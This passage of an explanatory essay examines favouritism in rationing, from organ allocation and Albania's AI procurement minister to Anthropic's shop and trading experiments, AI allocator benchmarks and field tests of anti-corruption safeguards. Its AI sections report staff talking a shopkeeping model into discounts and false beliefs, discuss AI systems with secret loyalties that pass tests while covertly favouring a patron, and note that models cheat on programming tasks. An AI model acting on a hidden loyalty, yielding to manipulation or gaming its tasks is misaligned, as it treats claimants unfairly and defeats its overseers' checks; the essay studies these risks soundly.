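### Who watches the list

For most of this period, the people who checked the system were close to those they checked. The government had used one contractor, the United Network for Organ Sharing, since 1984, according to the Government Accountability Office. The contractor ran the matching system and also examined departures from the list, with a peer review committee made up mostly of transplant doctors and procurement officials. The committee closed more than 99.5 percent of these cases without action.

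The government has started to separate these roles. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that the network now has an elected board independent of the contractor, and that the agency has compliance reports on all 55 procurement organisations. But the committee has become harder for outsiders to follow. It has met only in closed session since November 2025, and HRSA says this is why summaries of its meetings are not public.

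Patients also disagree with officials about the weights. In February 2026 the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups complained that somebody appeared to have overridden the unanimous advice of the network's lung committee. They asked how officials had used the expert advice and medical evidence. Officials may have had good reasons, but patients can't judge them because nobody has published them.

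### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a virtual assistant called Diella would become minister for public procurement. He promised that public tenders would be completely free of corruption, according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Favouritism was a familiar problem in Albania, which Rama called "a country of cousins" (quoted in Koha's *Albania created "Diella" to fight corruption*).

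So far, Diella has had the more modest job of helping people apply for government documents and services online. The government plans to use it to assess which bidder for a contract is best qualified, but as of August 2026 had not fully explained how this would work.

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with Microsoft and reports directly to the prime minister, as the Swiss journalist Nicole Anliker explains. AKSHI also runs several state databases and the website Albanians use for public services. In December 2025 prosecutors had its director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy placed under house arrest.

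Prosecutors have investigated 19 AKSHI tenders worth up to about 59 million euros. According to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026), they allege that officials and businessmen chose the winners in advance and inflated the prices, and that rivals faced threats and violence until they withdrew their complaints. The police arrested the last wanted suspect on 26 August 2026. A court had approved the seizure of more than 40 million euros in assets, but an appeals court overturned part of that decision.

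These allegations remain unproven. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that by mid-August prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and two company owners but had not indicted anyone, and that the suspect tenders did not include the development of Diella. On 12 October Karçanaj was still under investigation and had to report regularly to the authorities, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. This reporting requirement had replaced her house arrest.

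If the allegations are true, having Diella judge the 19 tenders honestly might have made little difference. If threats drive away all the bidders but one, an honest judge will pick the one that is left. An insider could also choose the scoring weights to suit a favoured company, which would win even if Diella calculated every score correctly. Say company A scores 90 for price and 60 for experience, while company B scores 70 and 85. If price counts for 60 percent and experience for 40, A wins by 78 points to 76. If each counts for half, B wins by 77.5 to 75.

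An insider who ran the system could go further and change how Diella scores bids. The government says people will be able to audit Diella's decisions, but an audit is less reliable if AKSHI, the agency under suspicion, also keeps the logs. No one has accused AKSHI of tampering with Diella.

### What the computer changed

Each case combines something that automation made possible with something that could have happened in an office full of paper files.

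| Case | Points of influence | What it shows about automation | What it shows only about the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Weights, records | One gap in the data can push back a whole group at once | Leaders were slow to correct a list after a warning |
| Henan | Overrides, records | A few people can restrict many others at a distance | Officials used health powers against people who wanted their savings |
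| US organs | All five, mainly overrides, records and handing over | A ranking does not bind the people who hold the goods | Targets rewarded speed, and reviewers rarely objected |
| Albania | Running the system, if the allegations are true | Nothing so far, because Diella had no working role in tenders | The agency that built a tool against corruption may have been corrupt |

The Henan case is the strongest evidence that automation itself adds to insiders' power. Without the health codes, officials would have needed police in other provinces to find 871 depositors and keep them at home. The organ system is closer to the Soviet pattern, because an official in 1980 could also have favoured a hospital, using a telephone and a refrigerated box.

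Computers also left better evidence of what insiders had done. Yu and colleagues could follow individual kidneys down the list, and the Zhengzhou commission could give an exact number of red codes. A Soviet family that lost its place to a football player had no such record. The computer records could still be unreliable, though, because some procurement staff had learned to enter whatever reason caused the least trouble.

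The Zhengzhou officials gave the program a false result to display, and the procurement organisations ignored the program's ranking. Neither group needed to alter the program that applied the rules. An inspector who tested only the program might have caught Stanford's mistake, but would have found nothing wrong in Zhengzhou or in Marcus's place at the top of the list.

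## Do AI systems favour some claimants over others?

Unlike the fixed rules used in Zhengzhou and the American organ system, a language model judges what claimants write, which gives people other ways to gain an advantage. They might persuade the model to favour them, or use a better AI to argue for them. Someone might also have built the model to favour them.

### Talking an AI shopkeeper into discounts

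In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Anthropic instructed it to make a profit.

Staff soon talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and many other customers used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It also gave Anthropic employees 25 percent off. When a customer pointed out that employees made up about 99 percent of its customers, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

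The employee discount gave hardly anyone an advantage because nearly every customer qualified, but the discount codes favoured people who asked for them. A Soviet shop assistant put aside a coat for somebody who could return the favour, whereas Claudius gave out codes without getting anything in return, so customers needed only the nerve to keep asking. This is more open than blat, but it still leaves out people who are shy or busy, or who assume that prices are fixed. The shop bore the cost of these favours. If Claudius had been allocating a fixed number of flats, each favour would have left another applicant without a home.

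*Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes several changes that Anthropic then made at once. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later 4.5, and could always see what it had paid for its stock. It also had an AI manager, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently.

Discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half. But while Cash refused more than a hundred requests for leniency, it approved about eight times as many, or more than 800. The shop gave three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits, and both cost it the full price of the item, so some of the generosity had just changed form. Anthropic thinks Cash was a poor check on Claudius partly because both ran on the same model and had the same blind spots.

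Procedures worked better. Anthropic made Claudius research costs and delivery times before it quoted a price, which led to higher prices and more realistic promises. Better instructions also reduced unwise discounts. However, the staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which probably explains part of the improvement.

Claudius also remained easy to deceive. During a vote on what to call the new manager, an employee said that everyone in their part of the company had voted for the same name. Claudius accepted this without evidence and, after further confusion, announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. An allocator that checked claims of need this loosely would reward applicants who lied.

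Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them act like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Its staff were deliberately looking for weaknesses, and the company had added no special defences against manipulation, so ordinary customers would probably have got less from Claudius. But people applying for a flat would have a stronger reason to manipulate an AI than people who wanted a cheap tungsten cube.

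### When one side has a better agent

People can also have an AI ask for goods on their behalf. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a week-long market that Anthropic set up in December 2025 for 69 of its San Francisco employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an AI agent with a $100 budget then traded for them. Nobody could step in once trading had begun. The agents haggled in ordinary language and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to hand over the goods.

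Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel, only one of which counted. In two, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants did not know that the models differed.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
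| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with deals, on a 7-point scale | 0.2 points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Fairness of deals, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

The stronger model, Opus, won better terms than Haiku. Half of all items sold for $12 or less, so a gap of two or three dollars is large. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. In the real market, people averaged 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At that rate, a person with Haiku would have lost about $14 on prices and missed some deals.

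The people who got worse deals mostly did not notice. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had. Chance could easily produce that split, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. These people had seen the results of all four markets. In an ordinary market, people would see only their own deals and would find it even harder to tell that a better agent could have done more.

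Telling an agent to bargain hard did not make up for a weak model. Some participants gave this instruction, and Anthropic found no clear effect on what they sold or the prices they got. Anthropic notes that this is somewhat at odds with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's instructions did affect how well their agents performed.

Other research has also found a gap, though its size varies. In simulated consumer markets, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2 percent more than buyers whose agents were as strong as the seller's. The paper gives the example of a shopper with a small model on their phone who has to bargain with a large merchant's much stronger model.

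*Agentic Inequality* (2025) points out that people can differ in whether they have an AI agent, how good it is, and how many they have. The number of agents could matter even where nobody bargains over price. If a city gave each vacant flat to the first eligible applicant, someone with a hundred agents watching the listings would have a large advantage over someone who checked them after work.

These experiments used money, but an agent dealing with a housing office could not simply offer more of it. It could instead look for a category that its client fits, collect the documents, write the appeal and follow it up every day. Soviet factories paid a tolkach, or fixer, to do much the same. A clever agent would have little influence over a points system that checks its records, but a good deal more over a model that reads letters and weighs circumstances.

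Agents could also make access more equal. A Lithuanian farm worker in the 1980s whose relatives were all farm workers had nobody to ask for help, and a capable agent, free to everyone, would have been a real improvement. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents could greatly reduce the power online platforms now have over their users. It also mentions two proposed remedies for unequal agents, a basic service for everybody and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability, but says the problem is unlikely to be easy to solve.

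### How models divide scarce goods

An AI allocator might treat people unequally even if nobody lobbied it. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 models as allocators in 63 test cases of 50 tasks each. Each model handed out the tasks, which stood for chances to work, to twelve recipients. These were smaller AI models of varying ability, identified only by codes such as AAA. The allocator could give most of the work to the most able recipients, or spread it around and get fewer correct answers for the same cost.

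The table compares some of the models with three simple rules. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient got, so 1 means equal shares. Efficiency measures correct answers relative to cost.

| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 0.64 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.59 | 53.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.53 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 0.42 | 44.3 |
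| Rule: choose at random | 0.82 | 33.8 |
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 |
| Rule: choose among the best performers so far | 0.25 | 122.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models put efficiency ahead of equality, but their figures can also be read as showing that the models allocate poorly. No model came close to the efficiency of the rule that favoured the best performers, and GPT-5 was both less equal and less efficient than DeepSeek-V3. On a combined score that multiplies equality by efficiency, choosing at random scored higher than 15 of the 20 models, and choosing whoever had received the fewest tasks scored higher than all of them.

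Reputation explains part of this. The allocators began with a public rating of each recipient, and several of the models that rank highest as chatbots kept relying on it after the results contradicted it. Work therefore went to recipients with high ratings but only moderate success. A Soviet commission that recognised a famous name on a petition relied on reputation in a similar way. The set-up may have encouraged this reliance, though, because the allocators could see only the three most recent rounds.

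Instructions also changed the results. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Promising the models rewards for equal shares, or threatening penalties for unequal ones, raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency. These promises and threats were in the standing instructions, which the operator writes, so the experiment shows how much influence the operator has but doesn't show whether a recipient could have got more by pleading.

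Deciding which homeless households to help first is closer to the allocation of flats. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had models make this decision and compared their choices with established scoring systems and with caseworkers' past decisions. The models were markedly inconsistent and predicted the caseworkers' decisions poorly. Disagreeing with caseworkers is not necessarily a fault, since caseworkers can have favourites, but inconsistency is harder to defend. If the outcome depends on wording or chance, two families in equal need can get different answers, and a family that can reapply in different words has an advantage over one that applies once.

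More recently, *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge their own share. Each model played one of four pirates dividing ten items, and its answers were compared with those of 150 people who had seen the same cases. In one case, a pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and gets a trophy and a jacket worth $73. By one common standard this share is fair, because it is worth more than $59, a quarter of the total. By a stricter standard, it is fair only if the pirate doesn't prefer someone else's share.

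The models tended to apply the stricter standard. When participants could see everyone's items and had to say whether their own share was acceptable, people accepted 73 percent of shares and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 30 percent. When asked instead whether to keep their share or swap it, people kept 31 percent and the model kept 26 percent. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate but made their own share worse, while a substantial fraction of people did.

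None of these cases involved need or merit, so they are weak evidence of how a model would rank families for housing. They are more relevant to agents that act for claimants. An agent this strict might turn down a flat its client would have been glad to get. The framing of the question also affects the answers a good deal, at least for people and some of the models, and in a real system the designer would choose the framing.

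### Would newer models behave the same way?

Most of these tests used models from 2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones. The findings about persuasion are probably the most out of date, because Claudius improved within a year and companies could train a shopkeeper to be harder to persuade. *Project Vend* shows that a capable model can be easily persuaded, but not how often a model from late 2026 would give in.

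The results about representation should hold up longer, because they depend on the gap between two models rather than on how good either one is. Agents have improved since Project Deal, but some people still have better ones than others. The gap in prices might shrink if even cheap models learned to bargain well. It might also grow, because the Anthropic employees had little reason to exploit one another and companies would have more.

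There is little sign that models become fairer as they become more capable. The answers of GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model that Han and colleagues tested, matched people's 61 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the small and much older Phi-4. In the task experiment, DeepSeek's newer V3.1 divided work less equally than V3. A new model may therefore not have fixed the problem, and its biases may differ from those of the last one. Anybody who wanted to use a model to allocate flats would need to test that model on applications for flats, using its actual instructions.

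### An AI built to favour someone

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss AI systems with secret loyalties, which are concealed dispositions to favour someone. They mainly worry that a few people could use such systems to seize power, but a system that allocates goods could also secretly favour some claimants.

An allocator with a hidden loyalty could treat nearly everyone impartially and break its rules only in the few cases that mattered to whoever it secretly served. It could do this wherever copies of it were in use. The favour would look like an ordinary decision, so there would be no override to record. Applicants would be unlikely to notice, as in the earlier example of a city with 100 flats. None of the experiments above looked for a hidden loyalty, and an allocator that had one could have passed them all.

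People disagree about how easily anyone could create such a system and keep it secret. One dispute followed the blog post *On Owning Galaxies*, which argued that property rights would not survive AI far more capable than people. The post asked whether a company head who had made such an AI loyal to himself would step down just because the board had a legal right to remove him.

Scott Alexander replied that the head of a company would struggle to get that far. AI companies write down how their models should behave, in a document often called a spec, and train the models to follow it. Alexander expected the training staff, the shareholders and the government to object to any change that made the models serve one man. To make the change secretly, the leader would have to replace the training staff with people who were loyal and extremely good at the job, since a mistake could be catastrophic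 for the leader as well. The new staff would then need perhaps months to change every important model, without anyone else in the company asking questions or telling the government. The company would also need a long lead over its rivals. Alexander compared this to the head of a hospital trying to get the staff to poison the 1 percent of patients he disliked.

A plot is much more likely to stay secret when fewer people are involved. If each conspirator independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping the secret, a plot of 20 people stays secret about 36 percent of the time, and a plot of five about 77 percent. A leader who chose the conspirators for their loyalty would have better odds.

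One critic made roughly that point, saying Stalin gained control largely by appointing loyal people, and the head of an AI company may already have more say over who holds key posts. Alexander replied that many people had spoken out against Stalin, but he had most of them killed or nobody else was strong enough to act. At OpenAI, by contrast, Alexander said members of several successive safety teams had criticised the chief executive, left and founded competitors.

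Another critic asked whether a whole company might turn its AI against everyone outside it. Colleagues would need less secrecy among themselves because they would all stand to gain, and the company could publish one spec and train its models on another. Alexander's account partly allows for this. He wrote that a leader would need the cooperation of at least some people in business and government, like those on the committee in *AI 2027*. Such a group would resemble a small nomenklatura more than a lone plotter.

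Others doubted that training on a spec works well enough for this to matter, since models still cheat on programming tasks. Alexander agreed that current models do not follow their specs fully. If training is that unreliable, it might fail either to instil the hidden loyalty a plotter wants or to make models treat the public impartially.

Alexander's argument is fairly convincing about a secret plan to make a leading company's models serve one person in everything. It is weaker for one city's allocation system, because a small contractor might build it and few people might ever examine it. An employee who noticed something odd would also have less reason to risk their job, since only some flats would be at stake. In Zhengzhou, five people were enough to falsify the health codes. Even the plan at a leading company would need fewer people if AI systems did most of the work of training new models.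 Alexander considered that possibility but thought it relied on implausible assumptions about who would have permission to do what.

A government might not need to hide the preference. Molotov's reserve of vehicles was official, and a ruler could have a similar reserve written into an AI allocator's instructions. The engineers would then have no secret to expose, and their objections would matter only if someone had the power to overrule the ruler.

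## Which safeguards have worked where goods are rationed?

Most tests of safeguards took place where a government or charity wanted fair distribution and the obstacle was a clerk, a shopkeeper or a village head. That is an easier situation than one where a ruler openly keeps a reserve for friends. Economists have run several of these tests as randomised experiments, mainly in India and Indonesia.

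### Asking what happened to an application

A ration card entitles a poor family in Delhi to free or subsidised food, but slum dwellers often had to pay a bribe to get one. Peisakhin and Pinto (2010) tested whether India's freedom-of-information law could replace the bribe in *Is transparency an effective anti-corruption strategy?* They recruited about 100 people who qualified for a card, most of them earning around $1.50 a day, and randomly divided them into four groups. The results below come from Yale Alumni Magazine's *Shine a light*.

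| What the applicant did | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Applied and waited | None | Most still waiting after a year |
| Added a letter of support from a local charity | None | Most still waiting after a year |
| Paid a bribe through a middleman | $20 | Card after 82 days on average |
| Asked officially about the application's status and the usual processing time | 25 cents | Card after 120 days on average |

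The bribe cost about two weeks' income, and the information request cost about a sixth of a day's income. The World's *Study finds Right To Info as good as bribery* (2016) describes the charity's letter as a subtle sign that the applicant had some local influence. The letter made little difference, so a weak connection helped much less than a bribe, though a call from a minister might have helped more. Officials found an information request harder to ignore because Indian law allows a commission to fine them personally for failing to answer.

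Peisakhin (2012), in *Transparency and Corruption*, repeated the comparison with both slum dwellers and middle-class applicants, this time for voter registration. Bribes again worked fastest, but information requests halved the typical wait, according to Times of India's *Don't pay bribe, file RTI plea* (2011). Officials normally dealt with middle-class applicants much sooner. Poor applicants who filed a request waited no longer than middle-class ones, but bribes did not close the gap.

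The Delhi groups had only about 25 people each. The requests may also have been just an easy way to jump the queue, since an official who receives one may deal with that application first and leave everyone else waiting longer. If every applicant filed a request, the advantage might disappear.

A request also helps only people who know what to ask. Sriraman describes a domestic worker in Delhi, Shweta, whose employer let her use his address for her application. She could not afford a middleman, and she even went to her councillor's house to ask for help. She did not know that the city had stopped issuing the cards in slums pending a new survey.

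### Telling people what they are owed

In Indonesia the government sent the information to people who had not asked for it. Its Raskin programme let the poorest 30 percent of households buy 15 kilograms of rice a month at about a fifth of the market price. Village officials collected the rice and had wide discretion over who got it. Eligible households typically bought about 5 kilograms and paid 42 percent more than the official price, and only 30 percent knew they qualified.

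Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment*, studied 572 villages. In 378 of them, chosen at random, the government mailed eligible households a card that stated how much rice they could buy. The researchers then measured

subsidy = rice bought × (market price − price paid)

The cards raised the average subsidy by 26 percent, from about 28,600 rupiah a month to 36,100. Ineligible households received as much as before, so the extra rice must have come from rice that used to go missing before it reached households. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that these losses, known as leakage, fell by 33 to 58 percent. Eligible households in the card villages were still better off 18 months later.

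Adding the official price to the card nearly doubled the gain. Villagers mostly got more rice rather than a lower price, which suggests that they used the card to bargain. The gain also doubled in villages where the government put up posters naming the eligible households and announced the cards over the mosque loudspeaker. People who were refused rice then knew that their neighbours knew they were eligible, which would have made it easier to complain together.

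Officials in Jakarta worried that village heads would stop distributing rice if every household knew its rights. More than 2,000 village officials had previously refused to take part in another programme because of protests over its list of recipients. In some villages, therefore, only the poorest tenth of households received cards. These households gained as much as cardholders elsewhere, but eligible neighbours without a card gained nothing.

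Even with the cards, households received only 41 percent of the subsidy they were owed, up from 32 percent. One reason for the shortfall is that many never got their card. Rural postmen relied on village leaders to tell them who lived where, and in several villages the project's staff found the cards still in a drawer in the village head's office.

Publishing information can also fail when nobody uses it. India posts every job in its rural work scheme online. Jeong, Shenoy and Zimmermann (2023), in *De Jure versus De Facto Transparency*, linked millions of these job records to local election results. They compared narrow winners with narrow losers, who should otherwise be similar. In the year after the election, the winners received three times as many days of paid work as the losers. Anyone could have looked this up, but villagers would have had to search for it, whereas the Indonesian cards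 gave each household information about its own rice.

### Auditing the accounts

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a gravel road with government money. Some villages learned before construction that the state audit agency would definitely inspect their project. The others faced the usual 4 percent chance of an audit. Auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

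Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug samples from each finished road to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken used this information to estimate what the road had actually cost, and counted the difference between that estimate and the village's accounts as missing money.

The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending from 27.7 to 19.2 percent, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. This is a large effect for an audit agency that many Indonesians considered corrupt itself. The auditors found faults in 90 percent of the villages, but most were missing receipts or skipped procedures, which seldom prove theft. Missing spending fell furthest, to about 6 percent, where the village head faced an election within two years.

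The audits also had an unwelcome effect on who got paid work on the road. About 30 percent of households had a member with such work, but the audits raised this share by 8 percentage points among relatives of village officials and by 14 points among relatives of the project's head. The auditors checked receipts but did not check whether workers were related to officials. Olken suspects that officials who could no longer steal as much gave jobs to their relatives instead, but he cannot rule out that they hired relatives because they trusted them to work well.

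If Olken's suspicion is right, auditing the money can push officials towards favours. Where goods are rationed, such an audit would miss these favours, because putting a coat aside for a dentist leaves the accounts in order. To find them, an auditor would need to look for connections between the people who received scarce goods and the people who handed them out.

Olken also tried having villagers do the monitoring. Sending hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money raised attendance by about 40 percent, but total missing spending hardly changed. The invitations did reduce missing wages, because villagers had a strong reason to check their own pay and much less reason to check gravel deliveries on everyone's behalf. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, because village officials could otherwise steer the forms to their own supporters.

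### Checking fingerprints

India's ration shops have a different weakness. A dealer can record a sale to someone who never came or does not exist, then sell the grain on the open market. To stop this, the state of Jharkhand required customers to give a fingerprint, which a machine in the shop checked against the national identity database.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), by Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, evaluated the change through an experiment that covered about 15 million people. Areas chosen at random got the machines first. On their own, the machines did not reduce leakage. They made shopping slightly harder for the average customer, and people who were entitled to food but had not yet linked an identity number to their ration card lost about 10 percent of their benefits.

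The state later used the machines' records to work out how much grain each dealer should still have, and delivered that much less. Leakage then fell a good deal, but so did the amount of food households received. Some dealers no longer had the grain they were recorded as holding, and their customers bore part of the shortage.

The fingerprint machines may have targeted the wrong kind of theft. Critics of the study point out in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* (Ideas for India) that leakage in areas without the machines had already fallen to about 20 percent by early 2017, and that at most 3 percent of ration cards were fake. Removing every fake card would have saved little. A more common problem was that dealers gave genuine customers less than their full ration, which the machines couldn't detect because they checked only the customer's identity.

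### Drawing lots

A lottery takes the choice of winners away from officials. In 2008 Oregon drew names from a list of about 90,000 people for places in a public health insurance programme. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues compared winners with losers in *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (2012) and found that the two groups had differed beforehand no more than chance would produce. This comparison is a useful test of any lottery, because if the organisers had favoured their friends, the winners would probably differ from the losers.

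In June 2009, 5,141 supposedly poor families in the Chinese city of Wuhan entered a computer draw for the right to buy 124 cheap homes. Six of the winners had consecutive application numbers. Shine reported that a mathematician told a local newspaper the odds against this were a thousand trillion to one. That figure seems far too high. If the applicants were numbered from 1 to 5,141, a fair draw would produce a run of six about once in a million tries, which is still rare enough to justify an investigation.

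Investigators found that a factory worker had asked a cousin, a programmer, to write a cheating program. Two temporary workers at the city's housing measurement centre put it on the government's computer. According to Shine's *4 on trial for home-draw scam*, the group took 760,000 yuan from 73 clients, or about 10,400 yuan (roughly $1,500) each. All 73 won, whereas a fair draw would have given homes to about two. Everyone else's chance fell from 2.4 percent to 1 percent.

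The fraud went beyond the program. Shine's *Homes for poor draw was a fraud* reports that some officials worked with housing brokers to fake documents for unqualified applicants. The six winners had also moved their registered addresses to another district a few days before the draw, perhaps to hide homes they already owned. The city sacked five officials, including a deputy head of its housing bureau.

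If the city had drawn numbered balls in public, the cheating program would have been useless. But people with false documents would still have entered the draw and reduced the chances of families that qualified. The fixers were also careless, and the public might never have noticed if their 73 clients had held scattered numbers.

Even when nobody cheats, a lottery gives a family in a damp basement the same chance as a family that merely wants a spare room. Officials can avoid this by first sorting applicants by need, but that gives them back some of their discretion.

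### Bidding with points

Feeding America, a charity that passes donated food to about 200 regional food banks, found a way to account for need without letting staff choose. Until 2005 it used a queue. It offered the next truckload to the food bank at the front, which had four to six hours to accept and then went to the back whether or not it did. A food bank's place in the queue depended on how much food it had received relative to the number of poor people in its area.

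The queue worked as Feeding America had designed it to. Prendergast (2017) calculated in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* that an area with 1 percent more need got about 1 percent more food. But food banks get most of their food from other donors, and headquarters did not know what they already had. It offered potatoes to Idaho's food bank when the warehouse there was full of them.

Charging money would have revealed what each food bank wanted, but it would have favoured those with rich donors. Feeding America therefore created a currency, called shares, that food banks can spend only on food. Twice a day they submit sealed bids for truckloads. Every night the system hands out the shares spent that day again, according to need:

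shares received = all shares spent that day × (own need score ÷ total of all need scores)

If food banks spend 10,000 shares in a day, one with 2 percent of the total need receives 200.

An invented example shows how this reveals need. Two food banks have equal budgets because they serve equally poor areas. One has plenty of potatoes, and the other is short of everything. The table shows how much each would benefit from a truckload.

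| | Cereal | Potatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Food bank with plenty of potatoes | 8 | 0 |
| Food bank short of everything | 6 | 5 |

If a queue gives each food bank one of the two truckloads at random, the total benefit is 13 half the time and 6 half the time, or 9.5 on average. If they bid with shares instead, the first food bank has no reason to bid for potatoes and can bid high for cereal. The second can get the potatoes for few shares and save the rest for the next load of cereal. This allocation gives a total benefit of 13 every time.

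A food bank gains nothing by exaggerating how much it wants cereal, because shares it spends on cereal are no longer available for milk. A planner who asks people what they need has no such check on their answers. Money provides the same check, but a rich bidder can outbid a poor one for something it barely wants. A food bank with wealthy donors cannot buy extra shares, so if it bids high, it wants that food more than the other food it could have had.

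The food bank directors were reluctant at first. One of them, John Arnold, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." The directors feared that bidding would favour big food banks with staff to spare, so the design committee added protections for small ones. These can borrow shares without interest, bid jointly for part of a truckload, or have a Feeding America employee bid for them. Sealed bids also stop anyone from waiting until the last second to outbid the rest.

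Under bidding, small food banks obtained 72 percent more food per client than large ones, according to *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022). The paper estimates that the switch from a queue to bidding made the food 21 percent more valuable, a gain of $115 million a year. *Choice by Design* (Altmann) fits a model to bids from 2014 to 2017 and simulates the old queue. It estimates that the gain from the switch was equivalent to having 32.7 percent more food, and that about 88 percent of food banks were better off. However, nearly half of that gain came from offering many truckloads at once, which lets food banks choose among them. About a third came from letting them show how much they wanted each load.

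The system was still in use in November 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025). It is good evidence that points can separate need from wealth, but weaker evidence that they prevent favouritism, because nobody had alleged favouritism in the old queue. People still set the need scores, and a committee of three food bank directors can grant extra shares after events such as a hurricane. This override could benefit the committee's friends.

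Business schools have used points to allocate places on popular courses. The economist Eric Budish showed in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (2011) that exactly equal budgets can cause a deadlock. Suppose two students with 100 points each want the last place in a seminar. At any price up to 100 both can afford it, and at any higher price neither can. Budish's solution is to make the budgets slightly unequal at random. If one student has 101 points and the other 100, a price of 101 gives the place to the first, so the random difference acts as a lottery. The Wharton School in Pennsylvania adopted a system based on this idea in 2013. Students report how much they value each course, and a computer finds the prices.

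Points would be harder to use for flats. A food bank bids every day, so it has a reason to save points for later, but a family may need only one flat in twenty years. If the points were good for nothing else, every family would bid all of them. The points would have to cover other goods too, such as holidays or cars. Families would also be tempted to sell their points for money, which would let richer families buy an advantage.

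### Living in full view

The Israeli kibbutzim relied mainly on their own members to prevent privilege. In these collective villages, the first of which dates from 1910, members traditionally worked without wages and shared what they produced. A general assembly elected the managers, who were expected to return to ordinary work after a few years. Members ate in one dining hall and lived in similar houses, so everyone would notice if a manager had better furniture, and anyone who felt cheated could leave.

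These arrangements kept differences in living standards small for decades, but they did not prevent a managerial elite from forming. In *Social Stratification in a "Classless" Society* (1951), the sociologist Eva Rosenfeld described two social layers, with respected leaders and managers above the ordinary members. Rotation took people out of one post but often moved them into another.

Reuven Shapira, an anthropologist and kibbutz member, went further in *Transforming Kibbutz Research* (2008), arguing that rotation could make managers more dependent on the leaders above them. Many managers moved on to jobs in the federations and companies that served all the kibbutzim. These jobs came with cars, expense accounts and trips abroad, while other members had to share vehicles. Managers who wanted another such job when their term ended needed the leaders' goodwill. The leaders did not rotate, and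 two of them, Yitzhak Tabenkin and Meir Ya'ari, each dominated a federation for more than forty years.

Shapira is a severe critic of the movement, and case studies cannot show how many managers lived this way. The privileges were modest compared with a Soviet minister's. But as with Soviet privileges, the car came with the post, and managers lost it when they left.

The freedom to leave was limited too, because people who left gave up their share of the common property, as the economist Ran Abramitzky explains in *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018). Skilled members were nonetheless more likely to leave than others, since they could earn more elsewhere. The threat of leaving was therefore most useful to the members the kibbutz most needed, who would often have included its managers. After a debt crisis in the 1980s, most kibbutzim gradually began to pay members according to their jobs.

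### When the people in charge object

Each of these safeguards has a gap that insiders can use, and each depends on people who could disable it.

| Safeguard | What it can miss | How people at the top could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | People who do not know what to ask, or are afraid to | Keep the rules secret |
| Audits | Favours that leave the accounts in order | Choose the auditors or ignore them |
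| Identity checks | Short rations for genuine customers | Register their friends as eligible |
| Lotteries | False documents that get people into the draw | Keep some of the goods out of it |
| Points | Errors in how the system scores need | Give their friends bigger budgets |
| Rotation and visible consumption | Privileges enjoyed outside the village | Stay in office themselves |

Governments may suspend even safeguards that work. The Indian state of Bihar changed how it funded its rural work scheme, paying for documented spending instead of forecasts and cutting out layers of officials. *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* reports a drop in claimed spending and in the number of fake households on the payroll, while a survey found no change in the work or wages that real people received. Muralidharan and colleagues list this reform among those that governments later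 suspended.

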